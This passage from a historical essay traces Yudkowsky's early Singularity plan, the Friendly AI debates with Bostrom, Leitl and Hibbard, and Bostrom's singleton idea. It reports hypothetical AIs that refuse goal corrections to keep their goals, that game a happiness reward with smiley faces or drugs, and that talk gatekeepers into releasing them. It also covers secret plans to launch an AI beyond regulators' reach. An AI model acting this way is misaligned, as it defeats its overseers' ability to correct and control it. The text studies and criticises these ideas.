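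Yudkowsky was comparing the dangers of hurrying and waiting, so to refute him critics had to show that waiting was safer, not just that a hurried AI was dangerous. The Plan includes a small example of how to weigh such choices. One action leads to a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, and another to a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of the Singularity. His rule was to multiply the probability of each future by its value, add up the results and choose the action with the higher total, but he did not finish the calculation.

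The first action gives a 50% chance of the Singularity and a 20% chance that neither it nor the war has happened yet. For the second action, the chances are 45% and 35%. If the Singularity is worth 1, the war 0, and a future with neither so far *w*, the first action is worth 0.50 + 0.20*w* and the second 0.45 + 0.35*w*, so the second is better whenever *w* is above one third. Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's 30% odds of survival might set *w* at 0.3, which makes the totals 0.56 and 0.555. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on how hopeful people are about a future in which neither has happened yet. Yudkowsky said he never used the arithmetic himself, and warned against using the method wherever small changes in the assumptions would change the advice.

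His pessimism about waiting had a weak basis. He argued that nuclear war was unlikely because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations, which nanotechnological weapons would lack. He expected powerful organisations to race for military uses of nanotechnology, then blackmail or attack one another, while individuals tried to seize control. But he admitted that he found this descent into chaos hard to picture in detail, and that he could find no account of the stages of nanotechnology's development or the weapons each stage would allow.

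### "The Plan to Singularity"

Yudkowsky wrote that he first saw the whole path to the Singularity before dawn on 28 April 1999. He had opened the Singularitarians list earlier that month. He published the Plan on 1 January 2000 and announced it to the Extropians the same day, with a target date of 2010 (Yudkowsky 2000, in *SITE*). In the Plan, he called 2005 preferable. He was choosing a deadline that would beat nanotechnology, and did not claim that either date was the most likely.

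He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he proposed that volunteers share the work of developing the AI's core as open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and improve. The model was Linux, a free operating system that had begun as a Finnish student's spare-time project. Every good idea would attract more programmers to an open project, whereas a closed one would have to spend scarce money to develop it.

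Companies would do much of the remaining work for profit. Yudkowsky wanted AI to help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply, not to replace human experts, as earlier AI businesses had promised and failed to do. Because people have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, he compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture one dot at a time. By his figure, information technology made up half of American capital spending, so even a modest saving would pay for an industry. An AI that understood programs would also be a step towards one that could rewrite itself.

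The technical plan had fourteen stages. It would start with Flare, a programming language whose programs would be easy for other programs to read and annotate, and Aicore, a framework for reasoning. A company would add a module describing aspects of its business, such as cash flow, and Aicore would supply general skills such as planning and prediction. Later versions would improve their own code. In the last two stages, a research team would build a seed AI called Elisson and run it until it became superintelligent.

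Yudkowsky described his development times as wild guesses. He hoped to release the first version of Flare within six to twelve months and a working Aicore in two or three years. He expected businesses to start using Aicore in large numbers after about four years, leaving six years for everything else. His main example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had found new strategies in games and new designs for circuits. He considered it the only real attempt to build a mind. He was asking volunteers to match Eurisko without access to its source code.

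The Singularity Institute, a charity, would support the work. Yudkowsky expected most of its money to come from rich individuals and private foundations, and set out what it could do at each level of funding.

| Stage | Funding | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Skeleton | $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to register the charity |
| Short term | $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one for Flare and Yudkowsky for Aicore |
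| Mid term | About $10 million | Development teams, professional writers, conventions and offices |
| Long term | $100 million to $1 billion or more | Work on the seed AI, research in cognitive science and publicity on a large scale |

He warned that even the number of zeros might be wrong. As a check, he noted that the Foresight Institute had spent $404,000 in 1997. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start the project and $300,000 would keep it going for three years. At the highest level of funding, he thought the Institute "should definitely" reach the Singularity. He gave no technical reason why any sum would guarantee this, and elsewhere in the Plan he wrote that creating a true mind would take more genius than any earlier breakthrough.

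The Plan also covered failure. If nanotechnology arrived before AI, the Institute would support space stations where some people could survive a war, and would prepare a cruder seed AI to run on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. If a nuclear war set civilisation back by decades, survivors would need buried records of AI research so that AI might arrive before nanotechnology the second time.

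### What changed in July 2000

After the Singularity Institute began work, Yudkowsky put a notice at the top of the Plan saying that much of it was obsolete. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not at that point intend to develop its AI as open-source software. He had compressed the long series of technologies into three stages of a seed AI, which a private research team would design. The advice on setting up an institute was out of date because one now existed. He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might need fewer resources. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

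Openness was meant to protect the project from the Institute's directors as well as to help find programmers. Yudkowsky had worried that the directors might lose their nerve when a seed AI was almost ready, or insist on unworkable rules like those that govern the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction. If they interfered, the engineers could take the public code and start another institute, and he wanted to publish the accounts and salaries to make leaving easier. A private project would give up part of that protection and leave outsiders less chance to notice a mistake in the design.

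### An AI with no imposed goals

The proposal depended on the belief that a superintelligence would do good. In 1998 Yudkowsky believed this because he expected a superintelligence to discover what is truly good and then act on it. He put this belief above loyalty to his own species. "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them," he wrote in his comment on Vinge's essay.

When a subscriber asked why he pursued the Singularity at all, Yudkowsky (1998) replied with an argument in three steps. He intended a seed AI to reason the same way, using what he called an interim goal system:

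1. **Start with no goals.** The AI begins with nothing that it values.
2. **Act as if something has value.** Either at least one goal has value or none does. If none does, every choice is worth zero, so that possibility cannot favour one choice over another, and the AI can ignore it.
3. **Pursue superintelligence in order to find out what has value.** The AI doesn't know what the valuable goal is, but a superintelligence could probably work it out and would probably do what is right. Creating one is therefore worthwhile as a means.

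The second step is arithmetic. If *u* is the chance that anything has value, a choice that would then be worth *V* has an expected value of *u* × *V* + (1 − *u*) × 0. As long as *u* is above zero, changing it scales the expected value of every choice equally and doesn't change their ranking. The third step is much weaker, because it relies on claims about superintelligence that the first two steps don't support. If nobody knows what is valuable, a superintelligence might just as well prevent it as promote it.

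Yudkowsky also assumed that moral questions have answers that hold for every observer, regardless of what anyone thinks. He argued that if this were false, he could do whatever he liked, and he would like to act as if it were true. That may justify his own behaviour, but it gives people with other preferences no reason to act the same way.

He wrote in the comment on Vinge that morality might instead be arbitrary, depend on the observer and come from evolution. "From this 'selfish' perspective, I could be suicidally wrong," he wrote, although he added that immortality and godhood might be worth the risk. He still preferred to follow the goal that would be rational if objective morality existed.

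He also had a practical argument against giving an AI fixed goals. A self-improving program may change the meaning of its own concepts. An AI told to serve humans might count robots as humans, or take "serve" to mean "exterminate". An AI whose goals all depended on its reasoning would have nothing left to pursue if that reasoning failed. When a subscriber called Samael asked what would stop such an AI from deciding that life was pointless and turning itself off, Yudkowsky (1998) answered, "Absolutely nothing." He regarded this as a "fail-safe", a design whose most likely failure is harmless.

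That covers only errors that make the reasoning collapse. An AI could also reach a false conclusion that seems consistent to it, and then act on that conclusion very skillfully. In August 1999 another subscriber asked Yudkowsky whether the most rational goal might be death, since almost any action brings a thing closer to destruction. An AI that adopted that goal might do great harm before it stopped.

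### Bostrom's and Fabulich's objections

Bostrom objected that knowing what is good differs from wanting to do it. Some very intelligent people are wicked, and he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He proposed building strong moral drives into a superintelligence, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky had admitted that there would be a "REAL problem" if superintelligences were not bound by morality, but he knew no way to find out whether they would be except by trying.

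Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong values, or if two of the values conflicted. A machine that valued human survival but defined "human" rigidly might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to upload or even relieve their boredom. Small errors might also grow as the AI improved itself. He gave imposed values a 1% chance of leading to paradise when the alternative was extermination. The constraints would also have to bind enhanced humans, which he thought reduced the chance to about 1 in 10,000. He even considered it immoral to guarantee that superintelligences would be kind to people and let them upload, because the right course might be something else.

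Yudkowsky's warning about badly specified values was serious, and Bostrom's short proposal did not answer it. But the warning does not justify the interim goal system, because programmers must also specify the instruction to find the correct answer and act on it, and they could get that wrong in the same ways. If no correct answer exists, or the AI finds it but does not act on it, his design offers people no protection.

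Daniel Fabulich attacked the second step of the argument in March 1999. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) pointed out that this step left out a third possibility, that goals have value only for particular agents. This possibility still affects the calculation. If an AI broke him down for spare parts, the result might be good for the AI and bad for him, and both judgements would be correct. He would then be right to oppose building it.

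Yudkowsky replied the same morning that his published account was out of date and that he had separated the interim goal system from objective morality. The AI now assumed only that one option in each choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This answers the engineering side of the objection, since the program can make choices with or without those words. But it gives up the moral case for building the machine, because people have no obvious reason to risk their lives for what is most correct to an AI.

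By March 2000 Yudkowsky was considering what to do if superintelligent minds did not all converge on the same final goals. He suggested that programmers could then give a mind instructions to follow for lack of anything better to do. These could include offering the chance to upload to his opponent in the discussion, a subscriber who called himself den Otter. This was a step towards Yudkowsky's later approach of designing minds to be benevolent.

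### Whether more time would help

Bostrom also questioned the hurry. He accepted that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb, but thought the answer depended on circumstances such as the state of nanotechnology, and wanted to take every precaution that time allowed. Yudkowsky replied that a delay would always do harm, and that circumstances affected only how much. He asked whether it was ever better to be stupid than smart with the world at stake. The question rests on the assumption that the new intelligence would work for the people who built it, which Bostrom doubted. In the same reply, Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, though they might be run over while trying to slow it down.

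Den Otter had a more self-interested reason to wait. In March 1999 Yudkowsky had written that superintelligent AIs might be no more hostile than enhanced humans, and that he didn't think people could "afford to be choosy" between them. Den Otter replied that they had to be choosy. He thought a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could transcend himself, which meant holding AI back until people could upload. He also proposed a spacecraft or a Mars colony where a few people could escape the danger. Yudkowsky replied, "We're all in this together." He put the chance that some people would transcend while others died at effectively zero, because he thought anyone whose self survived the change would not kill other humans.

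In the same thread, though, Yudkowsky worried about what den Otter might do as the first enhanced person, because someone in the early stages of enhancement might run amok before becoming wise. If that could happen, preserving a human self would not guarantee everyone else's safety. Yudkowsky recognised that the same concern applied to an early-stage AI when he asked whether the first superintelligence should begin as a human or a machine.

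### A small group acting for everyone

Yudkowsky expected a few people to make the final decision in private. *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, October 1999) describes how he hoped the Singularity would happen. In this scenario, the Singularity Institute asks in July 2007 to borrow the world's spare computing power for one day the following January, and announces an AI test in a press release that avoids the word "Singularity". The AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At nine that morning, American Eastern time, it begins to rewrite itself, and only a screen in one room shows the change. By ten it controls a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. By eleven its assemblers are spreading through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity happens everywhere at once, leaving "no time to panic".

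Less than three months later, the Plan dropped the worldwide network because it would attract public protest and regulation. Instead, the Institute would quietly rent a supercomputer for perhaps a couple of million dollars. If governments restricted AI research, the project should be ready to move to Australia or China, or to continue underground. Once the project succeeded, tiny machines would disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky thought writers must not lie to the public, but he allowed introductory articles to leave out the most shocking parts, as long as the reasons and risks they gave would still hold for someone who later read everything.

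In "The Plan to Singularity", Eliezer Yudkowsky asked who should decide how to program the last AI, and first answered, "Well, me, of course." More generally, he thought whoever knew most about the AI should decide. He considered the deep questions "engineering questions", so he did not want the directors, or a vote of Singularitarians or the whole planet, to settle them. He wrote that if the matter became political, people would ask who had given his group the power to decide the fate of humanity.

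Refusing to call the decision political does not answer that question. If every superintelligence would discover the same moral truth, it hardly matters who builds the first one. But if the result depends on what the builders put into it, they are choosing a future for billions of people who have not agreed to it. Fabulich's objection therefore undermined both the moral argument for the machine and the case for letting a small group act alone.

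### The target dates and what happened

| Date | What Yudkowsky said about it | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Preferred target, printed on his T-shirts | No Singularity |
| 8 January 2008 | Hoped-for day of the Singularity | No Singularity |
| 2010 | Target date of the Plan | No Singularity |
| Before 2015 | Realistic date for nanotechnological war | No such war |
| 2002 to 2020 | 95% chance that nanotechnology arrives in this period | Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler |
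| 2025, or 2040 at the latest | Singularity or extinction | 2025 passed with neither; 2040 is still to come |

The target dates for the Singularity were aims rather than forecasts, and Yudkowsky had called the one on his T-shirts "a touch unrealistic". His forecasts of nanotechnology do more damage to the case for haste, because they set its deadline. Humanity did have the years he thought it could not count on, and researchers could have spent them making AI safer. He had allowed for this, writing that he would be overjoyed to have until 2020 but that nobody could rely on it. People can reasonably prepare for a danger that never arrives. But if the preparation is itself an irreversible gamble with everyone's lives, they need good evidence that the danger is near, and he had very little.

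Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about software. Programmers now use AI widely to write and correct code, and AI companies use it to help build their next systems, much as he had proposed. But these systems came mostly from private companies that trained them on vast amounts of data with expensive hardware, not from volunteers assembling hand-written modules. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate in which Yudkowsky, More, Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, were still arguing about where AI would lead.

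## The proposal to build a benevolent AI first

Yudkowsky's original plan included no method for making an AI good, because he expected a superintelligence to find out what was right and do it. Bostrom had rejected that idea in his 1998 comment on Vinge's essay. He wrote that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values, and that people were wrong to assume that any sufficiently intelligent being would "revolt" and choose a worthier purpose. By this reasoning, greater intelligence would only make his imagined maker of park benches better at producing them.

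Much would then depend on the builders. Under Bostrom's "track hypothesis", the values of the first superintelligence would commit the future to one of a few tracks. He proposed this as an aid to forecasting, but it also implies that a mistake in those values would be permanent. His list of tracks omits values instilled by accident, so it is far too short if such mistakes are easy to make.

Bostrom (2003) argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that designers would choose a superintelligence's original motivations, and that it was crucial to make these friendly to humans because the superintelligence might become unstoppable. By then Yudkowsky had come to the same view and published a design for such an AI.

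### What Yudkowsky meant by Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001) set out the design in the nearly book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He sent a draft to the Extropians list for comment that spring, and the Singularity Institute launched it on 15 June. He defined a Friendly AI as one that would benefit people and avoid harming them, however far it advanced beyond human ability. This ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. To challenge people who thought they could keep a dangerous AI confined, he played the part of one in role-plays in 2002 and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it.

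He wanted to separate goals from factual beliefs. He imagined a planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road cars should use. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side achieves this. A Friendly traffic controller would share their aim and send cars to whichever side caused fewer accidents.

Sceptics liked to describe an AI that turns the whole solar system into computers to solve a famous problem in mathematics, killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that the story works only because everyone who hears it can tell that this is unfriendly, and that an AI could tell too if programmers could give it the same understanding. But Bostrom had already pointed out that knowing what is good differs from wanting to do it. The design therefore had to connect what the AI understood about human wishes to what it tried to achieve.

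### Why an AI would not share human motives

Yudkowsky thought futurists went wrong mainly by assuming that AIs would have human motives. He asked readers to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human hits back because of an instinct that evolved long before general intelligence, but a young AI might only conclude that it should stand somewhere else next time, or ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. To invent retaliation by itself, the AI would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, that people treat one another as friends and enemies, and that fear of being hit back deters attackers.

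Yudkowsky also described an AI that directs a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory. If someone who hates it removes one gigabyte, the AI predicts traffic less well but has no obvious reason to take the loss personally. It may still defend itself, because it needs the memory to do its job. He also warned that a traffic AI with no wider goals might run over pedestrians to speed up the cars. It would bear them no ill will, but it would never have had the thought that running people over is bad. Such an AI has neither human spite nor human decency, so programmers have to supply something in place of the decency.

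### A wrongly specified goal

In Yudkowsky's main example, a programmer tells an AI to love its mother and father. The AI decides that this means turning the universe into copies of the programmer. When the programmer protests and tries to change the goal, the AI refuses because it would make fewer copies with a different goal.

An AI needs neither malice nor bad logic to refuse a change to its goals. Suppose it has three final goals, and a programmer wants to delete the third. If the AI refuses, its future self will pursue all three, and if it agrees, only two. It judges both futures by its current goals, so it prefers to refuse. The stability that Bostrom expected of a superintelligence's values would therefore preserve mistaken goals just as well as good ones.

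An AI has no such attachment to a goal that is only a means to something else, and drops it on learning that it no longer serves that purpose. Yudkowsky wanted final goals to be open to correction in a similar way, and he called his method "external reference semantics". The AI treats its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and whatever the programmers tell it as evidence.

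He illustrated this with invented figures. An AI is 90% sure that some action is Friendly. If the action is Friendly, the AI expects the programmers to say so 80% of the time and almost never to say the opposite. If it is unFriendly, the AI expects them to say so 90% of the time and to call it Friendly by mistake 1% of the time. Out of 100,000 imagined cases, the results are:

| What the programmers say | Action is Friendly | Action is unFriendly | Chance that it is Friendly |
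|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "UnFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

A single statement nearly settles the matter. Silence slightly favours the action, because these programmers are more likely to comment on something bad.

The method also gives the AI a reason to let people correct it. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has an 81% chance of being Friendly, assuming that a plan based on a wrong description is never Friendly by luck. Doubt about the description usually affects every option equally, so it doesn't change the AI's choice. It matters when one option would cut the AI off from the programmers, because the AI would lose its chance to find out what it has got wrong. In another of Yudkowsky's illustrations, an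 AI has a 90% chance of choosing correctly if it asks and a 50% chance if it doesn't.

The incentive weakens as the AI becomes more certain, whether or not it is right. Everything in the table depends on the AI's beliefs about how often programmers make mistakes. If those beliefs are wrong, the AI can become confident of a false answer and see little value in asking again.

The second version of the example shows that attaching probabilities to goals does not by itself solve the problem. The programmer has added a higher goal, which the AI takes to be maximising his satisfaction with its goals. It immediately agrees that making copies of him was foolish, and offers to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible. The programmer meant his approval to be evidence about the goal, but the AI treats it as the goal.

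In the third version, the AI understands that its goals should be those a sane programmer intended. It accepts the correction, but has already transformed the American Midwest during the conversation. In the fourth, the AI remembers that it has misunderstood goals before, so before acting it weighs a ten-second delay against the harm it would do if it were wrong again. It asks whether the programmer really wants a universe full of copies of himself, learns that he doesn't, and becomes more inclined to ask in future.

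The fourth AI succeeds because it already knows a great deal, can tell which mistakes would be disastrous, and cares what the programmer meant. Yudkowsky described these abilities in ordinary English and had no program that could acquire them. His example explains more about how a Friendly AI should behave than about how to build one.

### Repairing the design and surviving self-modification

The programmers might also make mistakes in the method of correction. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to repair those as well, using what he called "causal validity semantics". Someone who means to type "friendly" and types "frqiendly" deletes the *q* because they didn't intend it. The AI should examine its own code in the same way and consider what its programmers were trying to achieve. It would treat typing errors, bad designs and bits of memory flipped by stray particles as accidents, and rewrite itself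 as its programmers should have written it.

In June 2002, Yudkowsky told the SL4 list that he had set out to create a strategy that would "always" work, whatever he could imagine going wrong. He sketched a conversation in which a programmer asks an AI called Aileen to notice how horrified the programmer is in each version of the story about loving one's parents. He said people should be able to have this sort of conversation with an AI that has causal validity semantics.

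The method also had to keep working as a seed AI repeatedly rewrote itself. An AI whose goal is to be Friendly has a reason to keep its later versions Friendly, since its code is only a means to that end. Yudkowsky suggested that it test itself in "wisdom tournaments", where it would imagine facing a problem with part of its design missing or wrong, then check whether the rest would have been enough to put things right.

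He also described a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof record of all the AI's inputs and the state of its hardware, from which people could reconstruct its history. Checking the whole record would take as much computing power as the AI had used since it first ran, and he did not expect the Institute to be able to afford this at the start. A cheaper system would write human-readable summaries of the AI's thoughts that the AI could not alter. This would work only if the summaries showed an intention to hide something before the AI acted on it. A later wiki page, also called *Creating Friendly AI*, describes a further safeguard, the "controlled ascent", in which programmers ask an AI to delay a hard takeoff until they have caught up.

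All of these repairs rely on the AI recognising mistakes. Yudkowsky compared this to a seed AI, which needs enough working code to improve the rest, and he accepted that some of what the programmers taught about Friendliness had to be correct from the start. But a fault in ordinary code often makes a program worse at its task, so tests can reveal it, whereas an AI with the wrong goal may pursue that goal extremely well and find nothing to repair.

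The AI would also have to trust the programmers, and it would do so partly because they had told it to. Yudkowsky admitted that this was circular but thought it harmless as long as the programmers were reliable. If they called a hundred statements 99% certain and only 95 turned out to be true, the AI would learn to read their 99% as 95%. A deliberate lie about something basic could do far more damage, because an AI that discovered it might have to doubt everything else they had taught it. He therefore warned programmers never to exaggerate their confidence in a rule in the hope of making the AI safer.

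### Whose values the AI would learn

Yudkowsky did not want the result to depend on which team built the AI. He divided a person into three layers: psychological traits that almost everyone shares, abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and individual beliefs and ideas. The AI would base its values on the first two, so a programmer's opinions should not affect them. He imagined combining the preferences of all humanity. Selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic wishes would reinforce one another.

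He gave the example of two children arguing over a chocolate bar. One wants all of it, and the other wants each of them to have half. He argued that giving the first child three quarters would not be a fair compromise, because equal shares were fair to begin with. He would settle such basic questions by majority vote, so the outcome would not change if 5% of people each thought it fairest to have the whole solar system for themselves.

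This cancels conflicting wishes but leaves any prejudice that most people share. Yudkowsky's decision to settle what is fair by majority vote was also a moral choice. He regarded his solution as very tentative and expected that an AI that had learned enough from people could correct his mistakes.

### Leitl's doubts

The Extropians had discussed the problem before Yudkowsky published his design, in a September 2000 thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?" When J. R. Molloy asked for a way to ensure that AIs stayed friendly, Leitl replied that he knew of none. He thought that only avoiding the use of evolutionary algorithms to build AIs until uploads were mature might work. Such algorithms generate many variants of a program and keep the most successful, so a programmer may never directly choose the surviving program's goals.

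In April 2001 Leitl wrote that he did not care what AIs wanted if they were powerful, growing exponentially and pursuing their own agendas. He expected this of any AIs under evolutionary pressure, and he asked people to wait until they were ready. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could eliminate every risk of extinction, so people should choose the smallest risk. He wanted Friendly AI before nanotechnology because success with Friendly AI would improve the odds of success with nanotechnology more than the reverse.

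Yudkowsky compared a definite 20% risk with a gamble that had a 1% chance of no risk and a 99% chance of a 60% risk. The gamble's overall risk is 59.4%, almost three times as high, yet he thought people who could not tolerate any risk would choose it. The comparison is sound, but he invented the figures, and they rest on the assumption that trying to hold AI back would almost certainly fail and that failure would greatly increase the danger. He asked Leitl to explain in detail why slowing down would reduce the risk, and said he had already explained why slowing down would increase it.

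By June 2002 Leitl and Yudkowsky were arguing about Friendly AI itself. Leitl thought an AI would either impose one group's fixed idea of morality on everyone or, if its rules could change, drift away from what people wanted. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would learn how people reach and revise moral judgements, instead of copying their judgements. He said the programmers would be only a sample of humanity, with no special claim on the AI. If Leitl's reasoning was better than Yudkowsky's, the AI should side with Leitl, even if Yudkowsky had built it. Yudkowsky added that he should never have raised the Sysop, his speculation about a single AI that would enforce basic rules everywhere, because people kept confusing it with Friendly AI.

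Leitl said he trusted neither Yudkowsky nor any other human to build a self-improving AI. "Okay, turn the problem over to a Friendly AI," Yudkowsky replied. That would help only if somebody had already built one successfully, which was what Leitl doubted. Yudkowsky had a better answer to the complaint that nobody could calculate in advance how such a mind would develop. He argued that a mind, unlike an ordinary program, can help its author find mistakes, provided it can see them as mistakes.

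### Hibbard's proposal to train machines on human happiness

A few months before Yudkowsky published his method, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed a simpler one in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Each machine would receive a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were unhappy, and would learn to act in ways that earned rewards. Nobody would have to define happiness in words, and engineers could begin with technology that they partly understood.

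The first dispute was over whether such a machine could change its values. In December 2002 a critic on the SL4 list objected that they would freeze as soon as the machine could modify itself. The reply, evidently from Hibbard, was that the machine would foresee how a change would affect its values and avoid any change that harmed them, which would lock it into serving human happiness. He saw this as an advantage. But the same reasoning leads Yudkowsky's imaginary AI to refuse to give up its third goal, so it would also lock in any error in how the machine measured happiness. Hibbard still expected some useful flexibility, because what makes people happy can change.

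In May 2003 Yudkowsky argued that a machine could satisfy the measure by drugging people or by making enormous numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions, according to the message that Hibbard quoted in reply. The design would seem to work until the machine was powerful enough to replace humans, so no earlier test would expose the fault. In *Creating Friendly AI* he had relied on a young AI making mistakes while people could still correct it, but an AI with this design might make no visible mistakes at that stage.

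Hibbard based his answer on the idea that intelligence is essentially a simulated model of the world. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), he had already said that advanced machines would simulate human relationships in detail and so learn to cope with conflicts between people and with the ambiguities of happiness. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005), he wanted a political movement to regulate the motives of such machines, and he also distinguished pleasure from the deeper well-being that psychologists call eudaimonic. This distinction partly answers the objection about drugs, but it requires machines to recognise a kind of well-being that is harder to identify than a smile.

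The dispute became more heated in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a book chapter whether a machine of this kind might cover the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused him of being "more concerned with dramatic effect than with truth". Hibbard thought Yudkowsky had imagined a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a small smiley face from a human face, which even simple neural networks (programs that learn from examples) can do.

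Yudkowsky replied with a well-known story, possibly a legend, about an army neural network that was supposed to find tanks in photographs. The pictures with tanks had all been taken in cloudy weather, so the network learned to recognise clouds. He argued that a network the size of a planet would have made the same mistake with the same pictures. Hibbard objected that he had proposed machines that learn from rewards given by outside trainers, using methods nobody had yet discovered, and not a network like the army's.

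Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell a picture from a person, but his machine would act on whatever earned it rewards. It might know that the mannequins were not people and still be rewarded for making them. Adding pictures of mannequins to the training would fix that one case, but engineers would also have to think of every other object that a very powerful machine might invent to trigger the reward. They could instead let the machine replace its original measure of happiness with its own better understanding, but then they would need a rule for deciding which changes were improvements. Yudkowsky had tried to supply such a rule but had no working version.

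In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky later outlined how such proposals tend to develop under criticism, from smiling faces to pleasure, happiness, "true happiness", and finally an instruction to do what people mean. Hibbard also changed his position. The list of his writings that accompanies *The Reductionist Apocalypse* includes a 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". In another paper that year, he proposed defining a machine's goals in terms of its model of the world, so that it would gain little by deceiving itself. The Singularity Institute gave him a prize for a paper on AI safety, and he became one of its research associates that December.

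### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gradually abandoned his faith in superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that he had spent a year or two relying entirely on the possibility of an objective morality. He gave up that position when he realised even an objective morality might need some starting content from the programmers. Once he had to think about what they should provide, he could also ask what would be worth doing if there were no objective morality. By 2001 he considered objective morality one possibility among others, and wanted an AI that could cope whether or not it existed.

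In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky revised his account of what a Friendly AI should try to do. He used "volition" to mean what people would choose if they were better informed. If someone asks for box A because they want the diamond they think is inside, but the diamond is in box B, their volition is to have box B. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. It would act where those wishes agreed.

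This replaced the overlapping preferences of 2001 with a prediction of how people would develop. The theory still had to specify how much learning and growth to allow and how much agreement was enough, and different answers might lead to different futures. Yudkowsky did not claim it was final. He joked that the text should stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that the insight had taken only two days.

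Yudkowsky's standard of evidence also changed. In 2001 he hoped to build an AI that could tolerate many errors by its programmers. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (Yudkowsky, 2005), he asked for a precise, tested model of the AI that assigned almost all of the probability to Friendly outcomes. The model should provide a technical assurance that the AI would stay Friendly, given its starting code and data and chips that worked as designed. This standard is much harder to meet, because a plausible account of how the AI would correct itself is no longer enough.

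In the autumn of 2008 Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his mistakes. He recalled that he had first thought about giving an AI a morality as a fallback, in case there was no objective one for it to discover. His exchange with den Otter in March 2000 supports this. He accused himself of finding new justifications for the same plan as the old ones failed, instead of admitting he was wrong. He concluded that if he had been able to carry out his early plans, he would have killed everyone despite his good intentions. Nobody had yet produced the kind of assurance he had asked for in 2005.

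## One controlling power or many

A superintelligence, even one that wished everyone well, might either share the world with rivals or hold power over all of them. Bostrom called a holder of such power a "singleton". In September 1998 he defined it for the Extropians list as a power that faces no outside competition and obeys only the laws of nature and its own standards. His "singleton thesis" was that a permanent singleton would form in the fairly near future.

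Yudkowsky had taken a singleton to mean a world without competition, but Bostrom pointed out that one could permit savage competition inside itself. In November Bostrom (1998) admitted that he still lacked a really good definition. He wrote that a singleton could be one mind or contain many independent ones, and that its main feature was avoiding waste on a global scale. It might have any of a large number of goals, such as letting humans and posthumans live as they pleased without coercion.

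*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) is a write-up of informal remarks that Bostrom had published in 2002. It defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. Possible singletons include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful friendly machine, and an upload that made itself superintelligent and took over. Even a moral code could count if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A world government would not count if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

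The definition is so broad that two people can agree on the forecast even if one expects all advanced cultures to come to share the same values and the other expects a machine to conquer the planet. Evidence for the first outcome does not support the second.

### Why Bostrom expected a singleton

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international institutions. He also expected better surveillance, lie detection and AI to make central control easier, though encryption might make it harder. A group with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use that lead to stop others from catching up.

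People might also come to want a singleton because it could solve problems that independent powers cannot. It could end arms races and prevent a race to colonise space. In a model of Hanson's, competing colonists in such a race would use up shared resources. Bostrom thought a catastrophe might build support for a singleton, as the two world wars had for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

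The historical trend is less regular than he suggested. Empires broke up during the twentieth century, and the United Nations grew from 51 member states in 1945 to 191 in 2002. The five permanent members of its Security Council can veto any action against themselves, so it is far from a singleton. The argument from a technological lead does not depend on this trend, since one event would be enough to create a singleton.

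Bostrom did not claim that a singleton would be good. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people may emigrate, its rivals may overtake it, and the example of better-run countries may inspire reform. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and surveillance and mind control might keep it in power forever. In December 1998 Bostrom had suggested giving a superintelligence a clause that allowed humans or their descendants to overrule its other laws by democratic decision (Bostrom 1998). The clause would help only if the machine were motivated to obey it, and a majority could still use it against a minority.

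### The Sysop Scenario

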